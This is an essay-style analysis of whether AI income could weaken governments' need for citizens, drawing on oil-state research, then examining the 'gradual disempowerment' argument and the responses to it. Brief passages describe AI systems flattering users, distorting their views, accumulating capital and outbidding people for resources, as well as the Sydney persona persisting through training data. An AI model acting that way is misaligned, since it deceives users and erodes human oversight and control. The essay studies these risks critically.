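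The main weakness of this evidence is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. When Ross allowed for all lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, according to a footnote.

Haber and Menaldo (2011) pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself as its income from oil or minerals rose and fell. Only 8 of 53 resource-reliant countries fitted the theory. In 19, more resource income went together with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

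Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries are barely relevant, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced companies to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

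When Andersen and Ross allowed for the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil had hindered democracy since then, even when they compared each country only with itself over time. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s. But after 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with at least $100 of oil income per person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500.

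Andersen and Ross's reply explains Haber and Menaldo's result well, but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Still, the change in timing is hard to explain if oil had no effect.

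The effect is mostly on dictatorships. A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil had no average effect on existing democracies. By analogy, AI income would be more likely to keep a dictator in power than to turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

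### What happened when a government began to collect tax

A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of taxation better than a comparison of countries. Jonathan Weigel studied one in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). It took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016, the provincial government sent tax collectors door to door in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to register property owners and ask for payment. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and hardly anyone did.

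The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also made residents about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. Taking part cost the average participant about as much as their household earned in a day. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

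Paying the tax did not make people more likely to take part. Those who had registered but not paid were more active, which suggests that they were bargaining. At the meetings, many residents asked for better services in return for paying in future. One resident, whose neighbourhood was eroding, asked, "Why should we pay?"

The experiment shows that people ask more of a government when it tries to tax them, at least where it has rarely done so before. It doesn't show that the government gave them what they asked for, or that people who had paid tax all their lives would lose interest in politics if they stopped paying. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, describes the wider evidence for a link between taxation and participation as considerable.

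A government that relied on AI could keep this link by taxing what people spend. But the link might be weak if people got their money from the government, because refusing to pay tax is a threat only when the government doesn't control where the money comes from. Suppose a household receives $1,000 a month in benefits and pays $270 of it back in consumption tax. If the household found a way to avoid the tax, the government could recover the loss by lowering the benefit to $730.

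### Norway and the Gulf

Norway invests its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, therefore warns that other countries may find Norway's example hard to copy.

Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion and where about three quarters of the people live in extreme poverty. Congo is a poor example, because those minerals are still in the ground, earning nothing, and the country has been through devastating wars. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. A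 broader study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which Drago and Laine also cite, is more convincing. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Even so, we can't learn from Norway how a democracy would treat citizens whose work it didn't need, because about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and most Norwegians work in other industries. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, argues that the experience of Norway, Australia and Chile does not support the claim that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing. AI, unlike oil, would compete with people for jobs in those other industries.

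The Gulf states are a better test because they rely on oil much more. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the output of AI models, uses rentier states as a warning and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 in every 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person as Oman, slightly over $8,000 a year, and also had one ruler from the 1970s on. But most of its people stayed extremely poor, and 109 of every 1,000 infants were still dying in 2010.

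Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain such differences by what rulers feared. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and used public services to win people over. Eibl and Hertog tested this explanation statistically by comparing how welfare developed in oil-rich and oil-poor countries across the world after different kinds of subversive threat. They conclude that movements seeking to overthrow the whole system push the rulers of oil states towards generosity. Such rulers had little financial reason to invest in people, so the generosity came from the second reason in step 1, people's ability to threaten those in power.

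Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that it would help people under a dictatorship with advanced AI. They argue that the ruler could return to repression at any time, and could use AI surveillance and drones to make revolt hopeless. The first argument is weaker than the second. Oman's public services kept improving for decades after the rebellion ended in the mid-1970s, so generosity can outlast the fear that led to it.

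Gulf citizens have gained more comfort than power. Most cannot vote their rulers out, and several governments have recently cut subsidies and introduced taxes. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) surveyed Qataris by having them choose between competing benefits, and found a clear order of priorities. A government could use such answers to cut the benefits people would miss least.

The treatment of foreign workers also counts against the view that states look after the people they need. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and they do most of the work. These states would stop functioning without them, yet they earn far less than citizens, receive few benefits and can be deported. Citizens do well because they belong to a small, privileged group. If one resident in ten is a citizen, oil income of $8,000 per resident comes to $80,000 per citizen.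 A country where nearly everyone is a citizen would find it harder to give each of them as much.

### How AI income would differ from oil income

| | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Main buyers** | Foreign customers | Businesses and households, at home and abroad |
| **Who gets the income first** | Usually a state-owned company | Mostly private companies and their shareholders |
| **Who does the state's work** | People | Increasingly machines |
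| **How long the income lasts** | Until the oil or the demand for it runs out | As long as somebody replaces the chips |
| **Effect on other jobs** | Leaves most of them to people | Competes for them |

An oil exporter can prosper even if its own people can afford nothing. AI companies that sell mainly at home, by contrast, would lose business if their customers lost their wages, so they and the governments that tax them would have some reason to keep household incomes up. But a government that gives people $100 to spend gets only part of it back in tax, which weakens this reason. Drago and Laine add that states, companies and rich owners could increasingly produce for one another instead of for ordinary consumers.

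Private ownership could make AI less dangerous than oil, at least at first. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a political problem once governments captured most of the profit. Governments would get only a fraction of AI profits through taxes, and if many people owned shares, they would have an income that didn't depend on the state. If only a few people owned the companies, however, they would gain the independence from citizens that oil gives a ruler.

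AI looks worse than oil in one respect, because a government funded by oil still needs guards and officials who might refuse an order, while AI could replace them. A government funded by AI would also have less reason to prepare for losing that income. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries because its oil will not last, and Drago and Laine link this effort to its reforms in the treatment of women. Drago points out that AI cannot run out in the same way. But data centres are easier to build elsewhere than oil fields, so governments would still have to offer AI companies reliable courts and electricity, though neither requires a well-educated population.

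### Why less need does not have to mean neglect

The evidence from oil states gives the least support to step 4, the claim that governments will stop investing in people once it no longer pays. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar financial incentives but treated their people very differently.

Drago and Laine defend this step by arguing that competition limits states' choices. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and co-authors, which gives the example of bronze weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Cheaper iron later made much larger armies possible, and power spread more widely. On this view, a state that spent its AI income on its citizens might fall behind one that spent it on more AI.

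How quickly this would matter depends on the rate of growth. Suppose one country reinvests all its AI income and grows by 10 percent a year, while another gives some of its AI income to its citizens and grows by 9 percent. After 20 years, the second country's economy would be about 17 percent smaller than the first's, which it could probably survive. If the growth rates were 30 and 27 percent, it would be 37 percent smaller. These figures support both sides of an exchange in the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, where one reader called such economic effects weak and slow compared with the danger of an AI-assisted coup. The reply was that selection between states is often slow, but calendar time may be the wrong measure when AI makes everything move faster.

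*Position* recommends passing a tax on AI output soon, before governments lose the incentive to look after their people. Acting early makes sense because people can bargain better while employers and governments still need them. But a tax alone would not ensure that the money reached citizens. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had plenty of money, and a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI would have finances more like theirs. The law would also have to say who receives the money, for example by paying a fixed share directly to every citizen, and citizens would need enough power to stop a later government from repealing it.

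## Whether the separate losses add up to a loss of human control

Citizens who wanted to stop a government from repealing their share of AI income would need another source of influence, such as their votes, their money or public opinion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of these could weaken together until people no longer controlled their societies. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

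### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy (explicit alignment), and the systems need people's work and thought in order to function (implicit alignment).
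3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

Patients steer a hospital explicitly when they complain, go elsewhere or vote for a party that promises more nurses. The hospital is also implicitly aligned with patients because the government needs healthy workers and nurses would object to neglecting their own neighbours. If machines did the nursing and most other work, patients could still complain, but the government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because no society has ever been without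 it.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt the first claim. They argue that an economy built around endless growth already conflicts with human wellbeing, and point out that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. If they are right, AI would speed up an economy that already serves people badly, which makes the fourth claim more important than the third.

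The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, culture and government. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities or keep basic freedoms, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

People could easily overlook the relative kind. Suppose AI systems owned 1 percent of all capital, all capital earned 20 percent a year, and the AI systems reinvested their whole return while people spent half of theirs. After 53 years, the AI systems would own more than half of all capital, but people's capital would have grown about 150-fold. The law does not currently let AI systems own anything, so someone would first have to change the law or find a way around it.

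Disempowerment also need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts it as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A society that had handed most decisions to AI but could still reverse this would not meet this definition.

Guesses about how likely humans are to lose control vary widely, and neither of the two below is based on data. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance, on top of other dangers from AI, that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that all humans could lose power even if developers solved the technical problem of AI alignment. But he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing extreme power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

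### Ideas that no longer need people to spread

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. Some ideas spread without doing their believers any good, but until now every idea has needed living people to pass it on, which has limited the harm it could do. For example, the Shakers, an American Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

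AI could remove this limit because it can produce, recommend and respond to ideas without human help. An ideology that ruined its followers could keep spreading as long as AI systems repeated it. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one before people learned to be wary of it.

Sydney is an early example of machines helping to preserve an idea. It was the moody, sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023, and it did little harm. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

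Human culture could also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous artists in North America, many of whom have better tools and wider audiences than ever, although their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

Davidson praises the point about harmful ideas but doubts that culture would turn against people who still had money. Even if AI produced nearly everything, Davidson argues, people would choose what to read and watch. Those who fell for destructive content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want, so those who produce it influence what people choose. One reader of their exchange suggested that a small share of the money spent on content might be enough to make beneficial content almost as engaging as the rest, so people could still choose it.

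*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of disempowerment, because people's values shape how they govern everything else. It cites recommendation algorithms as proof that AI can already radicalise politics and shift elections. Experiments suggest weaker effects. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that showing X users fewer hostile partisan posts warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

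Chatbots may be more persuasive, but that isn't necessarily harmful. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. These experiments are poor evidence about changes over decades, but they don't suggest that AI must push culture in a harmful direction.

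### Why the three systems might not correct one another

If companies stopped serving people, a government could regulate them, and if the government stopped serving people, voters could replace it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such corrections would be enough, for three reasons:

- **One system can influence another for any purpose.** The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.
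- **Repairing one system puts more weight on another.** If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend more heavily on the state continuing to treat them well.
- **The same incentives apply everywhere.** A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster rival, and so may an army or a government.

The history of tobacco also shows that correction can work. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 12 percent in 2022, after doctors, courts and governments overcame much of the industry's influence. But this took decades and depended on people in each of those institutions who could act against the industry.

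In the discussion of his critique, Davidson asked why the three systems would not keep one another on a good path, since they start out serving people fairly well. A made-up example shows that this could go either way. Suppose the economy and the state each start with a score of 80 out of 100 for how well they serve people. Each system raises the other's score by 4 points a year while its own score is at least 60, but lowers it by 2 points a year when its own score is below 60. If automation lowers each score by 3 points a year, both scores rise. If it lowers them by 5 points a year, both fall slowly from 80 to 60 over 20 years and then drop to zero in the next ten.

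Whether the separate losses add up to a loss of human control depends on whether people repair social systems as fast as those systems weaken, and nobody has measured either rate. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that experts on one system tend to rely on another to solve the problem. For example, an economist might count on the state to redistribute income without asking what would keep the state responsive. This is a good criticism of plans that simply assume one system will keep working, but it does not show that all the systems would fail.

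### Whether ownership, votes or loyal AI would be enough

Davidson's main economic objection is that if nobody earned wages, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest the money for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Firms that use AI to stay competitive have no obvious reason to let it own the proceeds.

Kulveit replies that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office collects revenue on behalf of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Another reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly and gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and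 later kings gave way partly to avoid the same fate. The aristocracy is therefore the better precedent, because many of its members lost influence gradually while staying rich.

Ownership also protects only people who own assets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American figures on the Gini scale, where 0 means everybody has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of publicly traded shares more than 0.9. Davidson accepts that the result could be extreme concentration of power among a few humans. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in the leading AI companies. This partly changed when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, but people without savings still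 cannot buy any.

People would presumably keep the vote as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to decide less as politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. It is unclear how much ordinary voters decide even now. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect independent of the views of the rich and of interest groups. Later researchers replied that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about nine in ten of these questions, and that when they disagreed, each group got its way about half the time. Even if the later researchers are right, these voters also had jobs and could strike, so the studies did not measure what votes could achieve alone. Votes would achieve even less if automated officials and soldiers obeyed only the government.

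A capable AI system that acted faithfully for its user could read every bill, expose a misleading campaign and coordinate with millions of others. A comment on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which let people walk for themselves instead of being carried. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates for this purpose. But Kulveit expects AI systems that work for companies and ministries to serve those institutions, whose interests may differ from those of citizens or even of the people nominally in charge. Even a loyal AI could not restore the leverage of workers whom a firm could replace at no loss.

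Competition for customers might not produce loyal AI either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' view of reality, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated conversations higher when this potential was greater. The study measured a risk to individuals, which is far from a loss of political control, but it suggests one way the first could lead to the second. If teams that take their values from AI outcompete people working alone, more of the economy's work will reflect the AI's values.

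This finding supports one step in the best case Davidson could construct for the paper's conclusion. In his scenario, hundreds of firms sell non-hostile AI that flatters its users and plays down distant dangers, because customers prefer it. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority, and eventually AI systems use more than 99 percent of resources for purposes that people would consider worthless. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but unlikely. He expects political leaders and heads of AI companies to want truthful AI for themselves, to learn from it that they are losing control, and to be few enough to agree on a response. That is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but an agreement among these leaders would do little to protect everyone else.

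### How much time people would have

Weak links could keep people necessary for decades, which would delay what the third claim describes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while many tasks still needed people, workers would keep much of their leverage.

People could lose a good deal of influence before machines can do everything. A government might automate its police, tax office and propaganda while the country still needed electricians and carers. Those workers could bargain with their employers, but people can be indispensable and still have little political power, like foreign workers in the Gulf states.

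Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They recommend using the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Davidson is also fairly optimistic if the process is slow, because people could study the problem as it appeared and use AI to help solve it.

This objection gives more reason to doubt that the change will come soon than to doubt the argument itself, which does not require a sudden advance. Slow institutions can delay protections as well as automation. The European Union, for example, has postponed its rules on human oversight. Waiting can also make a decision to delegate work to AI harder to reverse. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people delegate work because AI is more efficient,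 lose the ability to do it themselves, and then find it harder to resist delegating more. Slow change helps people only if they use the time to keep those abilities and build protections.

### What could replace wages and leverage

Mowshowitz knows of no good solution to gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. Existing proposals do more to replace the income that people get from work than the influence it gives them:

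| Proposal | Income | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cash transfers** | As long as the government pays | Only through politics |
| **A public investment fund** | A dividend, if the government keeps paying it out | Mostly in the hands of the fund's managers |
| **Personal shares in companies** | A part of profits | Some, if people can vote their shares |
| **Personal claims on compute** | Rent, if people can lease out their claims | Some, if people can withhold them |
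| **Collective bargaining over data** | Small so far | Some, while developers need new human data |

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state gains leverage over people who live on its payments, but whether it can use that leverage depends partly on how the payments work. In rural Hungary, mayors influenced who got public-works jobs, and Isabela Mares and Lauren Young found that some threatened to withhold the jobs from people who voted the wrong way. American Social Security, by contrast, pays everyone who meets fixed conditions. Andrea Campbell found that it made older Americans more politically active, partly by giving them a benefit to defend. A payment to everyone under a fixed rule should therefore create less dependence than one an official can take away from particular people.

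A government can still cut a payment for everyone at once. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker halved it from about $2,050 to $1,022 because of a budget deficit. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017, and the dividend now depends on a political decision each year. Alaskans could still rely on their wages. Similarly, in the exchange with Davidson, the reply on Kulveit's behalf argued that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry.

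Shared ownership may be harder to take away. Growiec and colleagues compare policies for an economy in which AI can do every essential task. In their model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital, including computers and robots. They favour giving everyone a share of this capital, which they call universal basic capital, or taxing it to pay a basic income that rises with capital income. The tax on AI output that *Position* proposes would eventually have little effect in this model, because AI software becomes so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income.

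At first, a tax-funded payment and shared ownership of capital, the two policies that Growiec and colleagues favour, can pay people the same amount. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the capital, which earns 1,000 a year. A 40 percent tax on those earnings, shared equally, gives everyone 40 and leaves the owner with 640. Dividing 40 percent of the capital equally among the ten has the same result. But the owner would have a reason to lobby for the tax-funded payment to grow slowly. If the payment grew by 5 percent a year and the economy by 10 percent, after 20 years the payment would be about 60 percent smaller relative to the economy. Income from shares would keep pace with the economy without a new decision each year.

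Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell these shares, because sales could concentrate ownership again. This rule protects people's income, but they could no longer threaten to sell, which is a shareholder's simplest threat, so they would need voting rights to have any influence over the companies. Davidson suggests a variant in which the state pays everyone from AI taxes, requires them to invest the money and lets them spend only the return. The state would no longer have to renew the payments every year, but it would still have to protect the investments.

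In one version of the model, AI systems control their own earnings and use them to buy capital. People's share of the economy then shrinks towards zero, but inequality among people may fall. Falling inequality would therefore not show that people were keeping control.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or donate. This comes closer to replacing the leverage people get from working, because a large group could refuse to lease its compute to a company or government. But somebody else would run the data centres that held the chips, so people could refuse only if the operator obeyed them or a court forced it to. Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan for governments to limit the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue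 to citizens. This would give citizens an income but leave the government in control of the supply.

Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018 that organisations similar to unions should bargain over people's data. The sums per person may be small. In 2024, Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. That is less than a dollar for each of the roughly 73 million people who used the site daily, and the money went to Reddit. Users also cannot easily take back what a model has learned from them. Specialists with rare knowledge could charge more, but they would lose leverage as AI learned what they knew or practised on tasks whose results a computer could check.

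Some proposals aim directly at preserving human influence. O'Neill and colleagues propose treating AI as a commons and favouring tools that make people more independent, rather than AI agents that act for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. They also suggest requiring that people can understand what AI produces in areas such as law. They expect limits on AI mostly to delay the loss of human influence, because a company or country that ignored the limits could gain an advantage over those that kept to them.

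### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, described a view, reportedly common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI.

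Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared government by AI to autocracy in the post, which is quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Supporters of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei argued that even if this were true, people should not give up self-government for efficiency or security. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

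Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about AI being just a tool without making their products any different. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him calling their position "vibes-based". Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei.

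The Straits Times cites two earlier remarks by Amodei. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give orders to humans, and in February 2026 he spoke of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Neither remark contradicts his post, because the first was a prediction and the second fits the distinction he draws between AI governing people and AI doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

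But that distinction does not answer the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control one task at a time. A minister who asks AI to draft a budget has delegated one task. If AI also forecasts the budget's effects, answers the opposition's questions and makes the payments, and nobody in the ministry can check its work, the minister governs only in name. Davidson would accept much of this if the AI were reliably well aligned, and thinks it could be a serious mistake to keep such decisions from AI. Amodei's argument against autocracy would rule out this arrangement even if the AI's budgets were better. To apply that argument, a parliament would have to decide which of these tasks ministers must still be able to do, or at least check, without AI.
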